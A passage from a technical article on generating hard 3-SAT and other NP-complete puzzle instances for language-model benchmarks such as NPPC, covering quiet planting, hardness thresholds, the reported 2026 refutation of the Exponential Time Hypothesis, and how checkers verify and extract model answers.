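The generator needs only a small change. When the hidden assignment satisfies a drawn clause, the generator keeps the clause with probability 1 if one literal is true, 0.618 if two are, and 0.382 if all three are. An 80-clause formula then takes about 122 draws, compared with 91 for simple planting.

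If q is below 0.618, literals disagree with the hidden assignment more often than they agree, and Jia and colleagues call the formulas deceptive. At q = 0.5, only 47% of literals agree, and a majority vote does worse than guessing. The next table shows what a local search encounters in each kind of formula. It gives the average share of clauses that an assignment satisfies, depending on how much it agrees with the hidden one. The values follow from equations derived by Achlioptas and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues.

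| Agreement with the hidden assignment | Simple planting | Hidden pair | Balanced (q = 0.618) | Deceptive (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86.1% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| 40% | 86.6% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 90.6% | 89.5% | 89.1% | 88.6% |

A random assignment agrees with the hidden one on about half of the variables. From there, with simple planting, moving towards the hidden assignment satisfies more clauses. In a balanced formula, small steps in either direction barely change the number of satisfied clauses. In a deceptive formula, moving away from the hidden assignment satisfies more clauses.

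Deception works only if there are enough clauses per variable. At low ratios, deceptive formulas also have solutions far from the hidden one, and a solver that follows the misleading clue finds them easily. Above a certain ratio, these other solutions disappear. Jia and colleagues calculated that this ratio is at most 5.6 for q = 0.5. In their experiments, zChaff was slowest, Survey Propagation stopped working and WalkSAT's running time rose sharply at about the same ratio.

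They found balanced formulas about as hard for zChaff as random ones, and deceptive formulas somewhat harder at a ratio of 5.5. Survey Propagation failed on balanced formulas at a ratio of 4.25, as it did on random ones. The difference was largest for WalkSAT, whose running time at a ratio of 5.5, with 50 to 600 variables, grew exponentially on balanced formulas and even faster on deceptive ones. It grew only polynomially on simply planted formulas and those with a hidden pair. With q = 0.4 and only 200 variables, WalkSAT could not solve formulas with ratios above 5 within 100 million steps.

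### Quiet planting

The balanced formulas resist a solver that considers one literal at a time, but a better solver can consider pairs. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, aimed for a stronger property they called quiet planting, in which the instances have the same statistical properties as random ones apart from the extra solution.

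Their main example was graph colouring, where simple planting is already quiet over a wide range. If the colours are equally common, nodes of every colour have the same expected number of edges, so a node's edge count gives no information about its colour.

Krzakala and Zdeborová tested this with five colours and 100,000 nodes. Walk-COL, a local search program similar to WalkSAT, made the same progress on planted graphs as on random ones. They then added edges until random graphs no longer had a colouring, leaving only the planted colouring and similar ones. None of the methods they tried found a solution in polynomial time when nodes averaged fewer than 16 edges. These methods included Walk-COL and simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less and less often.

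Above 16 edges per node, the planted colouring became easy to find. The general limit is (c − 1)² for c colours, which gives 16 for five colours and 4 for three. Krzakala and Zdeborová conclude that planted 3-colouring is easy at every density. NPPC uses three colours and reaches 30 nodes and 80 edges, an average of 5.3 edges at each node. Krzakala and Zdeborová's result is about very large graphs, so it is weak evidence about graphs of 30 nodes. But if NPPC plants its colourings in the simple way, adding nodes will not eventually make its instances hard in the way five-colour instances can be.

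Other problems also allow quiet planting. *Hiding solutions in model RB* (2021) covers random constraint problems in which the number of possible values per variable grows with the number of variables. According to its title, planted instances are "almost as hard as unforced ones". However, Krzakala and Zdeborová noted that their method did not cover 3-SAT.

Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, extended quiet planting to satisfiability. Their analysis predicts that simulated annealing solves balanced 3-SAT easily at any ratio of clauses to variables. Above a ratio of 2.991, the search moves toward the hidden assignment. Below it, the formula is like a random one, with so few clauses that annealing finds some solution in linear time. The analysis uses methods from statistical physics, which give precise predictions but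 not proofs. Jia and colleagues measured exponential times for WalkSAT, a different algorithm, so the two results are compatible.

The weakness comes from pairs of literals. In a random clause, two literals have the same truth value under the hidden assignment half of the time. In a balanced clause, all pairs match if three literals are true, but only one pair in three matches otherwise. This works out at 38%, so knowing one variable gives some information about its neighbours. Let c be the probability that two literals match minus the probability that they differ. For 3-SAT formulas without a clue in single literals, the formula that Krzakala and colleagues give for the point where the hidden assignment becomes easy to find reduces to

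ratio = 1 / (6c²).

For balanced formulas, c is 0.382 − 0.618 = −0.236, which gives a limit of 2.99. For a hidden pair, c is −1/3 and the limit is only 1.5, well below the ratio at which random formulas stop having solutions.

To make harder formulas, a generator has to bring c closer to zero, which it can do by using fewer clauses with exactly two true literals. Suppose 70% of clauses have one true literal, 10% have two and 20% have three. The average is still 1.5 true literals per clause, but pairs now match 46.7% of the time and the limit rises to 37.5. By this calculation, ratios between about 4.27 and 37.5 give formulas whose only solutions are near the hidden one, without giving local search or message passing a useful clue to it.

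Leaving out clauses with two true literals would make c exactly zero, but it would also make the formula easy to solve. Every clause would then have an odd number of true literals, a condition that can be written as a linear equation in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. A program can solve such equations by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time. The 10% of clauses with two true literals hinder this method because they give wrong equations. They offer little protection at small sizes. With 80 variables, a program that picks 80 clauses at random avoids all the wrong ones about once in 4,600 tries, and a computer can run that many eliminations in seconds. With 1,000 variables, the chance is about one in 10⁴⁶.

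Krzakala and colleagues considered formulas of this kind, together with similar earlier ones, the hardest known satisfiable 3-SAT instances. Longer clauses also help, because the balanced q-weighting then has a hard range of its own:

| Literals per clause | Balanced q | Random formulas lose their solutions at | Hidden solution becomes easy to find at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 4.27 | 2.99 |
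| 4 | 0.839 | 9.93 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 21.12 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 0.966 | 43.4 | 111.1 |

### The link to one-way functions

A generator that reliably produced hard puzzles together with their solutions would also give cryptographers a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given an output, an efficient program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Much of cryptography depends on such functions.

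Let f be the function that takes the generator's random seed and returns the instance without its solution. Computing f is easy because it only requires running the generator. Anyone who could invert f, by finding a seed that produces a given instance, could run the generator on that seed and read off a solution. So if the instances are hard to solve, f is hard to invert.

Conversely, any one-way function gives hard instances with known solutions. If a random input x produces the output y, the problem of finding an input that gives y has a known solution, x, and is hard by assumption. Checking an answer takes polynomial time, so the problem translates into a 3-SAT formula, and x provides the planted assignment. The best-known candidate for a one-way function is multiplication of two large primes. At the sizes cryptographers use, the corresponding formulas have millions of clauses, so they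 are no use as prompts for a language model.

Hard planted instances therefore exist exactly when one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. It is not known whether P differing from NP would imply that one-way functions exist. If P differs from NP, every fast algorithm fails on some 3-SAT formulas, but perhaps no generator can produce those formulas together with a solution. A benchmark's instances can therefore be easy even if they are large and the problem is NP-complete.

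### Evidence from restricted solvers

Researchers can show that large families of algorithms fail, even without a proof for all algorithms. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) does this for statistical algorithms. These algorithms can only use answers to questions about randomly drawn clauses, such as how often x5 appears with "not", and never work with the whole list of clauses. Simulated annealing, many gradient-based methods and most standard approaches to convex optimisation have versions of this kind.

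Feldman and colleagues assign each planting method a number r, the smallest number of literals in a clause that a solver must examine together to detect any difference from a random clause. Simple planting has r = 1 because single literals are biased. The hidden pair and the balanced formulas have r = 2, and clauses with an odd number of true literals have r = 3.

For r of 2 or more, they prove that efficient statistical algorithms need roughly n^(r/2) clauses to recover the hidden assignment, where n is the number of variables and logarithmic factors are ignored, and they give an algorithm that succeeds with about that many. With 10,000 variables, that is about 10,000 clauses for r = 2, a million for r = 3 and a hundred million for r = 4. The planted solution is typically the only one left after about n log n clauses, or some 100,000 here. When r is 3 or more, an instance with a clause count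 between these two thresholds therefore typically has a single solution that no statistical algorithm can find efficiently.

A generator can easily reach r = k − 1 for clauses with k literals. For 3-SAT that is only 2, so the number of clauses needed is proportional to the number of variables. This agrees with the limits calculated above, which are fixed ratios such as 2.99 and 37.5. An evaluator who wants a solution to stay hidden as the ratio grows should use clauses with four or more literals.

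Gaussian elimination is the main exception, since it works with exact equations rather than averages. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that no other polynomial-time algorithm does better. Applebaum and Lovett disproved an earlier version of the conjecture with an algorithm that fixes some variables and then uses elimination. The current version requires a fraction of completely random clauses, which make elimination useless. An evaluator can't simply add random clauses, because the hidden assignment would make one in eight of them false and the formula might have no solution. The clauses with two true literals in the 70–10–20 mix also make elimination useless, and the hidden assignment satisfies them.

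Feldman and colleagues prove the same lower bounds for inverting a function that Oded Goldreich proposed as one-way in 2000, which supports his proposal. The function takes a string of bits and computes each output bit by applying one fixed rule to a few input bits at randomly chosen, publicly known positions. Inverting it resembles finding a planted assignment, with each output bit as a clause.

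Ahmadi and colleagues have since extended the approach to hide several solutions and let the evaluator choose how they differ. They use error-correcting codes, which are sets of bit strings that differ from one another in many places. For clauses with three literals, the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 allow up to three planted solutions without leaving a clue in single literals. Longer clauses allow more solutions and hide them better. Ahmadi and colleagues report that these instances were among the most challenging in a programme for testing new solvers run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. These instances too need some noise to protect them from Gaussian elimination.

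### What no generator can do

Simple planting can produce every solvable 3-SAT formula, because any solution of the formula could have been the hidden one. But it rarely produces hard ones, because at high clause-to-variable ratios nearly all the formulas it generates contain the majority clue.

Generators that also produce no-instances face a stricter limit. Suppose a program could produce every instance of an NP-complete problem, each correctly labeled "solvable" or "unsolvable", in time polynomial in the instance's length. The random seed for a no-instance would then be a short proof that it has no solution, because anyone could rerun the program with that seed and see the label. Most computer scientists expect that some no-instances have no short proof. If they are right, every fast generator with correct labels must miss some instances.

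## How hard are the generated instances?

NP-completeness describes a problem's worst instances, so the formulas a 3-SAT generator usually produces may still be easy. A formula with a million clauses is trivial if none of its variables is negated, because setting every variable to true satisfies it. Even a difficult instance is difficult only for particular methods. As Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) point out in *Hard Instances on Demand*, any instance can be solved immediately by an algorithm that stores its answer.

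A generated instance may be easy because of clues left by planting. Badly chosen size settings can also make an instance easy, even if the generator leaves no clues.

### Where random 3-SAT is hard

For random 3-SAT formulas of a given length, difficulty depends mostly on the clause-to-variable ratio. Formulas with few clauses per variable are easy, those near a ratio of 4.27 are hard, and those well above it are easier again. Fravel and colleagues trace this observation to Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) and Selman, Mitchell and Levesque (1996).

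The pattern follows from how a solver works when it sets one variable at a time. Whenever a clause has only one literal that could still be true, the solver must make it true, which may force further values. At a low ratio, there are so many solutions that the solver rarely reaches a contradiction. At a high ratio, a few choices force many others, so a wrong choice leads to a contradiction almost immediately. Near 4.27, there are few solutions or none, and the solver often has to set many variables before it finds out that an early choice was wrong.

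Fravel and colleagues' timings show the peak in difficulty. They ran MiniSat, a standard solver, on formulas with 200 variables. One random formula with 854 clauses, or 4.27 per variable, took 0.94 seconds. The hardest formula they found in a large random sample with 1,000 clauses, or 5 per variable, took 0.07 seconds. When they let the number of clauses vary, the hardest formula in the sample had 852, or 4.26 per variable.

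These times also show that a hard-looking formula can be easy for a solver if it has few variables. Running time near the peak grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a formula with 80 variables takes far less than a second at any ratio.

### NPPC's 3-SAT levels

NPPC's 3-SAT levels, which end at 80 variables and 80 clauses, all have a ratio of 1, deep in the easy region.

At that ratio a simple rule nearly always works. If a variable appears only without "not", setting it to true cannot hurt, and if it appears only with "not", setting it to false cannot hurt. Either way, all its clauses become true and the solver can cross them out. This may leave other variables with only one sign, and the solver repeats the step. Take the formula

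(x1 or x2 or not x3), (not x2 or x3 or x4), (not x2 or x3 or not x4).

At first, x1 is the only variable that always appears with the same sign. Setting it to true removes the first clause. After that, x2 appears only with "not", and setting it to false removes the other two clauses.

A short calculation shows when the rule clears a large random formula. Let r be the ratio, and pick a literal in some clause. Let q be the chance that the clause's other two literals fail to remove it. The opposite literal appears 3r/2 times on average, so the chance that at least one of those appearances survives is 1 − e^(−3rq/2). A clause stays only if this happens for its other literals too, which gives

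q = (1 − e^(−3rq/2))².

Below a ratio of about 1.637, the only solution is q = 0, and the rule removes almost every clause. Above it, a core of clauses remains in which every variable appears both negated and unnegated.

At NPPC's ratio of 1, the first pass removes about half of the clauses. Of 80 clauses, about 38 remain after one pass, 17 after two, 6 after three and 1 after four. If the generator plants a solution in the simple way, slightly fewer remain, with 36 after one pass, 15 after two, 4 after three and less than one after four.

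NPPC's hardest 3-SAT level therefore requires a lot of bookkeeping. A model that applied the rule without mistakes would need to go through a list of 240 literals about five times. Longer formulas with the same ratio of clauses to variables add more bookkeeping but hardly any search. The generator lets an evaluator set the number of clauses, so one could ask for 80 variables and 340 clauses instead.

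### NPPC's other levels

Several other problems have published settings that a short program can handle by brute force or with a textbook method. The table gives the highest published level of each and the amount of work that follows from its settings.

| Problem | Highest published level | Method | Work, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | 40 nodes, cover of 20 | branch on an uncovered edge | about a million branches |
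| Subset sum | 600 numbers up to 2,000 | table of reachable sums | 720 million table entries |
| Bandwidth | 8 nodes, bandwidth 2 | try every ordering | 40,320 orderings |
| Betweenness | 8 elements, 6 triples | try every ordering | 40,320 orderings |
| Hitting string | 70 patterns of 10 symbols | try every string of 0s and 1s | 1,024 strings |
| Set splitting | 20 elements, 500 subsets | try every split into two groups | about 524,000 splits |

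For vertex cover, the program picks any edge that the cover doesn't yet touch. At least one of the edge's two ends must be in the cover, so the program tries adding each in turn and repeats. The cover can hold only 20 nodes, so there are at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, branches, compared with 1.4 × 10¹¹ possible sets of 20 nodes.

A better rule produces far fewer branches. The program picks a node with at least three neighbours and either puts it in the cover, which uses one place, or leaves it out, which forces all its neighbours in and uses at least three. When no such node remains, the graph consists of paths and loops, which are easy to cover. The largest number of branches with k places left is T(k) = T(k − 1) + T(k − 3), and T(20) is 1,278.

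For subset sum, the program keeps a table of all the totals it can reach and updates it once for each number. With the numbers 14, 23, 31, 42 and 57, the table starts with 0, contains 0 and 14 after the first number, and contains 0, 14, 23 and 37 after the second. Different selections with the same total share one entry, so the table never has more entries than there are possible totals. For 600 numbers up to 2,000, that is at most about 1.2 million entries, and the 600 updates take seconds.

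This doesn't contradict the NP-completeness of subset sum, because the table grows with the size of the numbers, not with their number of digits. A hundred numbers of thirty digits each would need a table too large for any computer. NPPC's subset-sum puzzles also have many solutions. The 600 numbers can be selected in about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ ways but have at most 1.2 million possible totals, so on average more than 10¹⁷⁴ selections produce each total.

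The bandwidth problem is to order a graph's nodes on a line so that joined nodes are at most a given number of places apart. Eight nodes have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Higher levels don't always have more nodes. Level 5 has fewer nodes than level 4 (five instead of six) and fewer orders (120 instead of 720), but its limit is stricter (2 places instead of 3).

In set splitting, the task is to divide some elements into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. Level 9 has 10 elements and 1,000 subsets. At most 961 different subsets can contain elements from both groups, and a division into two groups of five gives this maximum. A solvable level-9 instance must therefore repeat some subsets.

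Graph 3-colouring comes closer to a hard region. Random graphs stop having a 3-colouring at an average of about 4.7 edges per node, and NPPC's levels range from 3 to 5.3. But the largest graphs have only 30 nodes, which a solver that colours one node at a time and backtracks can handle easily. For the travelling salesman problem, NPPC stops at 40 cities. Fravel and colleagues ran Concorde, the standard exact solver, on 58 classical instances with up to 300 cities, and its median time was about a tenth of a second.

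These counts are for a program. A language model without tools has to write out its search as text. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 used between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) on 3-SAT formulas that it solved. At that length, a full vertex-cover search of 1,278 branches would leave at most 16 tokens per branch. The published levels can therefore be hard for a model working in text even though they are trivial for a program, so a low score on them is evidence about how the model works through a problem, not about the limits of computation.

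### Setting levels by models' success

To choose NPPC's levels, Yang and colleagues first picked size settings by hand, then ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the resulting instances. They used the models' success rates, rather than solver times, to put similar settings in order and to avoid levels at which every model scores 100% or 0%. The intended scale runs from over 90% success at level 1 to under 10% at level 10.

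Yang and colleagues did not measure difficulty with a solver such as Z3, a general-purpose program for logical constraints, because a puzzle that is hard for a solver may be easy for a language model, and vice versa. Solvers search systematically and fail when they run out of time or memory, while models rely on learned patterns and fail through faulty reasoning or gaps in their training. They add that no single solver suits all 25 problems. They also argue that using models to help set the difficulty is not circular, because people choose the settings and the models only help to order them and check the range.

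Solver effort and model difficulty are more closely related than the argument implies. Pati and colleagues note that ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, measures difficulty by the number of dead ends the solver Z3 reaches, and that models' accuracy on it falls sharply as the puzzles grow. Solver time would still have been useless at NPPC's sizes, because nearly every instance would take a fraction of a second, and success rates are the natural measure if the purpose is to rank models.

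Setting difficulty levels by models' success rates also makes it harder to tell why a level is difficult. A long prompt, awkward arithmetic and a large search all lower the success rate. At the top level of NPPC's shortest common superstring problem, the prompt is over 50,000 tokens, and a model may fail because it can't process that much text accurately.

The difficulty levels also depend on the models that Yang and colleagues used in early 2025. They present the fall in accuracy to below 10% as evidence that NPPC is hard for current models. But some of that fall comes from the design, because they chose the range of settings partly so that models would fail at the highest levels. It is more informative to compare models at the same level and to see how quickly each one's accuracy declines.

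Yang and colleagues also describe the higher levels as harder in theory, but their settings do not support this claim. They excluded problems in P because a model with code could solve them with a textbook algorithm. At the published sizes, a model with code could solve at least the problems in the table above the same way.

Pati and colleagues use both measures in *MathConstraint*. Their generator records the solver's time on each instance, the number of variables and constraints, and, where possible, an estimate of the number of candidate solutions. An evaluator can make a set harder by changing the size ranges before generation or by discarding instances that the solver finished quickly.

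For the main set, they then kept an instance only if at least one leading model failed on it. This removes puzzles that no longer separate the models, but it also biases the scores. A model may fail an instance by bad luck and solve it on a second attempt, so some of the selected puzzles are easier than their selection suggests. If one model is much weaker than the rest, its failures alone can let in puzzles that all the others solve easily. Scores on such a set are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary instances of the same size.

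### Searching for hard instances

An evaluator can search for hard instances instead of relying on random ones. People who test algorithms have long distrusted random instances. Fravel and colleagues quote David Johnson's warning that they "may actively mislead us as to the difficulty of the problem". His example was the travelling salesman problem, which becomes easier as the number of cities grows if the distances are random and depend on the direction of travel.

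Fravel and colleagues measure hardness as the processor time a chosen solver needs. Their 3-SAT search works as follows:

1. Write a formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses as a list of 3,000 numbers, each standing for one of the 400 literals.
2. Let an optimisation program propose such a list and turn it into a formula.
3. Run three different solvers on the formula and record the fastest time, so that a formula counts as hard only if it slows all three.
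4. Report the time back to the optimisation program, which uses it to choose its next proposals.

The optimisation program needs no knowledge of logic. Fravel and colleagues first tried up to 256 optimisation methods with 15,000 proposals per run, then gave the best ones five runs of 100,000 proposals each. They recommend that others start with only the 20 methods that did best in their own trials. They timed the winning formulas again on a single machine because timings on their shared computers were unreliable.

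The hardest formula took the fastest of the three solvers 12.0 seconds. A typical random formula of the same size took about 0.01 seconds, and the hardest one from a comparable random search took 0.47. When the number of clauses could also vary, the search ended at 889, a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.4, close to the known peak in difficulty. The ratio explains only part of the difficulty, since an ordinary random formula at the peak was still about 13 times faster to solve.

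They found similar gains elsewhere:

| Problem | Hardest instance from the search | Hardest random instance |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, 200 variables | 12.0 s | 0.47 s |
| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | 8.0 s | 0.79 s |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 nodes | 0.48 s | 0.28 s |
| Scheduling 10 jobs on 5 machines | 238.6 s | 4.5 s |

Concorde took more than three times as long to solve the 20-city instance as the hardest of the 58 classical instances, which has 229 cities. So size is a poor predictor of difficulty, even within a single problem.

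The hardness often depended on the solver. March, a solver that the search had not used, finished the 12-second formula in 0.63 seconds. Some instances were hard for Concorde only with particular random seeds. One took 9.97 seconds with the seeds used in the search but 1.31 seconds with new ones. This partly supports Yang and colleagues' view that instances that are hard for a solver need not be hard for a language model, because they aren't always hard for another solver.

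These instances can't go straight into a test that asks for a solution. None of the formulas that Fravel and colleagues list in their 3-SAT comparison has a solution, and their hardest Hamiltonian-cycle graphs narrowly fail to have a cycle. For the travelling salesman problem, most of Concorde's work seems to go into proving that no shorter tour exists, which a model asked only for a short tour wouldn't have to do. A simple method that repeatedly swaps pairs of legs came within 1% of the best length in 262 of 300 attempts on the 8-second instance.

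Fravel and colleagues cite Sleegers and van den Berg, who looked for hard graphs with 14 nodes. The hardest graph they found without a Hamiltonian cycle took about 28 times as much searching to solve as the hardest one with a cycle. An evaluator who needs solvable instances should therefore search only among those, for instance by starting from a planted solution, and expect smaller gains in difficulty.

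An evaluator could also search for instances that a language model fails, using the model in place of the solver, but this would be expensive. Yang and colleagues paid $522 to run OpenAI's o3-mini on NPPC, or about five cents for each of some 10,800 instances. At that price, five runs of 100,000 proposals would cost about $24,000, and a single attempt at each instance would give a noisy signal. The solver-based search costs less per proposal, but Fravel and colleagues still estimate a few hundred to a few thousand processor-hours per problem for the procedure they recommend.

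### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

Until October 2026, computer scientists who wanted a stronger claim than "no polynomial-time algorithm" usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring factors polynomial in the formula's length. Roughly, each additional variable would multiply the worst-case work by at least some fixed factor. The fastest known algorithms took about 1.31ⁿ steps, or c ≈ 0.39.

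The hypothesis is false. On 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model used 14 million output tokens and had no human input. The algorithm also counts a formula's solutions, and the proof is formalised in Lean 4, so a computer can check it. OpenAI announced its own refutation, also found by a model, on 26 October, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary one in November. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites all three.

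The improvement is extremely slow to take effect. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the running time as

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The factor after n replaces the constant c, and it shrinks very slowly as n grows. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the factor would be 0.97 for a million variables. The value for the older algorithms is 0.39, and the factor would fall below that only at about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

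The actual crossover points are larger still:

| Algorithm | Size below which it gives no advantage |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, main version | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI, faster version | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |
| Anthropic | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables |
| Any algorithm of the same "grid" type as Anthropic's | about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables |

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider derives the two figures for OpenAI from the OpenAI paper's own parameters. Below those sizes the algorithm tries all assignments, so it does this for every formula that could fit into any computer's memory. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, attributes the third figure to Anthropic's own analysis. The last figure is a limit from *Lowered crossover points* that holds whatever constants such an algorithm uses.

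The refutation extends to some other problems in the benchmarks. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among those that now have subexponential algorithms. It doesn't find such algorithms for several problems whose solutions must be connected, because the natural way to express connectedness in logic uses about n log n variables, and with that many the new running times are no longer subexponential in n.

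In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it. The new algorithms are slower than that on large inputs, because their exponent, n · log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n^0.99 and stays above it. If the hypothesis holds, the worst-case work for 3-SAT still grows much faster than any polynomial.

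P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026. The closest recent result concerns an algebraic counterpart, which is about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November that one such formula, the permanent of a matrix, needs more than polynomially many. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this, and since the late 1970s researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for proving that P differs from NP. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as writing two days later that he felt such a proof was "not far".

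After the refutation, evaluators of language models can no longer cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a reason to expect worst-case work to grow by a fixed factor with every added variable. The usual argument for using NP-complete puzzles assumes only that P differs from NP, which still stands. The older solvers remain the better choice at 80 variables and at 80 million, so nothing changes in practice at those sizes.

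Resolving P versus NP would not tell us how hard a benchmark is. A proof that P equals NP might come with an algorithm too slow to use, as Basu and Sabin note. If P and NP were proved different, NPPC's 3-SAT formulas would still be as easy to solve as they are now.

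## How does a checker decide whether an answer is right?

A checker goes through the problem's requirements one by one and accepts the answer only if it meets all of them. Checking time depends on the length of the instance, so a formula that a solver needs hours to solve takes no longer to check than an easy one of the same length.

### The checks for the three example problems

For 3-SAT, the answer is a list of true-or-false values, one for each variable.

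```
check_3sat(n, clauses, answer):
    if answer is not a list of exactly n true/false values: reject
    for each clause:
        if none of its three literals is true: reject
    accept
```

At NPPC's hardest level, the program reads 80 values and then looks up at most 240 literals.

For vertex cover, the answer is a list of nodes, numbered from 0.

```
check_vertex_cover(n, edges, k, answer):
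    in_cover = n entries, all false
    for each v in answer:
        if v is not a whole number from 0 to n-1: reject
        in_cover[v] = true
    if more than k entries of in_cover are true: reject
    for each edge (u, v):
        if in_cover[u] and in_cover[v] are both false: reject
    accept
```

With the table in_cover, the program doesn't have to search the whole answer again for every edge. At the hardest level, with 40 nodes and a cover of 20, a solvable graph has at most 590 edges, because the 20 nodes outside the cover cannot share edges with each other. The final loop looks up two entries per edge, so it looks up at most 1,180.

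For the travelling salesman problem, the answer lists the cities in the order of the tour.

```
check_tour(n, distance, limit, answer):
    if answer does not have exactly n entries: reject
    seen = n entries, all false
    for each c in answer:
        if c is not a whole number from 0 to n-1: reject
        if seen[c] is true: reject
        seen[c] = true
    total = 0
    for each city in answer:
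        total = total + distance to the next city (from the last, to the first)
    if total > limit: reject
    accept
```

With 40 cities, the program checks off 40 entries, adds 40 distances and makes one comparison. The instance contains 780 distances, but the check uses only those on the tour. Without the test for repeated cities, the program could accept an invalid tour. In the four-city example, going back and forth between A and B gives a length of 8, which is shorter than the best valid tour, at 10.

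Doubling the number of cities doubles the time needed to check a tour, and doubling both the variables and the clauses of a formula doubles the time needed to check an assignment. Doubling the nodes of a graph can quadruple its edges, so checking a vertex cover can take four times as long. In each case the time grows polynomially, as the definition of NP requires.

### Testing the answer against the instance

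None of these programs uses the planted solution. In the running 3-SAT example, the generator hid an assignment with x1 and x3 true, then kept five clauses. Suppose a model answers that x4 is true and the other three variables are false. This answer differs from the planted assignment in three of the four variables, but it is correct because it makes all five clauses true. The first is true because of "not x3", the third because of x4, and the other three because of "not x1".

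A grader with a single answer key would reject this assignment and four other correct ones. The problem gets worse as formulas grow. An 80-variable formula at NPPC's ratio has an enormous number of solutions, so a model is very unlikely to find the one on the key. For tours, the grader could reject even the tour on the key, because a model can start a 40-city tour at any city and go in either direction, which gives 80 ways to write it.

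Pati and colleagues check answers to *MathConstraint* by adding the model's values to the original constraints and running the solver again. In the running example, they would add "x1 is false", "x2 is false", "x3 is false" and "x4 is true" to the five clauses. The solver then has no choices left to make and only reports whether there is a contradiction. One program can therefore check all 39 problem types. However, the check uses the same translation into constraints that produced the label, so comparing the two won't reveal a mistake in the translation.

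### Finding the answer in the response

A model responds with free text, often including pages of working, while the checker needs a list. Another program has to find the answer first. NPPC's prompt asks for it in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, in a field called "solution". Yang and colleagues search the response for these patterns in order, and use a looser one only if the stricter ones find nothing:

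1. a fenced block labelled "json"
2. the word "json" followed by text in curly braces
3. any text in curly braces

If a pattern matches more than once, the program takes the last match. It then removes any comments, parses the text as JSON and reads the "solution" field. If any of these steps fails, the model gets no credit for the instance.

Yang and colleagues applied a looser search to all models because QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, often left out the "json" label. A stricter search would have rejected these responses even when their solutions were correct.

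Accepting looser formats could not fix most of QwQ-32B's failures, however. Its responses reached the limit of 7,500 tokens in 64.53% of cases, and many contained no finished answer to extract. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens did not significantly improve its success rate. Several other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also made more format errors at higher difficulty levels, so some of the decline in their scores may reflect those errors rather than wrong solutions.

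The published extraction code can still miss correct answers:

- Suppose a model gives its answer in unlabelled braces and then adds, "So the cover {1, 3} touches every edge." The last text in braces is now {1, 3}, which is not valid JSON, and extraction fails.
- If a model writes a draft in a labelled block and its final answer without one, the program finds the draft and never looks for the final answer.
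- JSON spells its truth values "true" and "false". A model that writes "True" and "False", as the programming language Python does, gets a parsing error.

An extractor can also inflate a model's score if it collects every candidate in the response and accepts the answer when any of them passes, because the model can then list several guesses. A random assignment satisfies a level-1 formula about half the time, so two random guesses would succeed about three times in four. Taking only the last match prevents this.

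Other evaluators specify where the answer must appear. In *NP-Engine*, a framework with ten optimisation tasks, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tell the model to end its response with "Answer:" and the solution. When Pati and colleagues let models run code, the model submits its answer through a separate function call, so the checker normally doesn't have to search the text for it. If the model uses all eight rounds of tool calls without submitting, a strict parser reads its last message instead.

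A response that stops at the token limit can look like a badly formatted one. To avoid this, Srivastava and colleagues shrink a puzzle until its expected length in tokens is at most 85% of the model's limit. They also flag responses that come close to the limit, so that an evaluator can tell whether a model ran out of tokens or answered wrongly.

### Shortest tours and missing solutions

Confirming that a tour is the shortest is hard for the same reason as confirming that an instance has no solution. If all distances are whole numbers, proving that a tour of length 300 is the shortest means proving that no tour has length 299 or less, or that the instance with a length limit of 299 has no solution.

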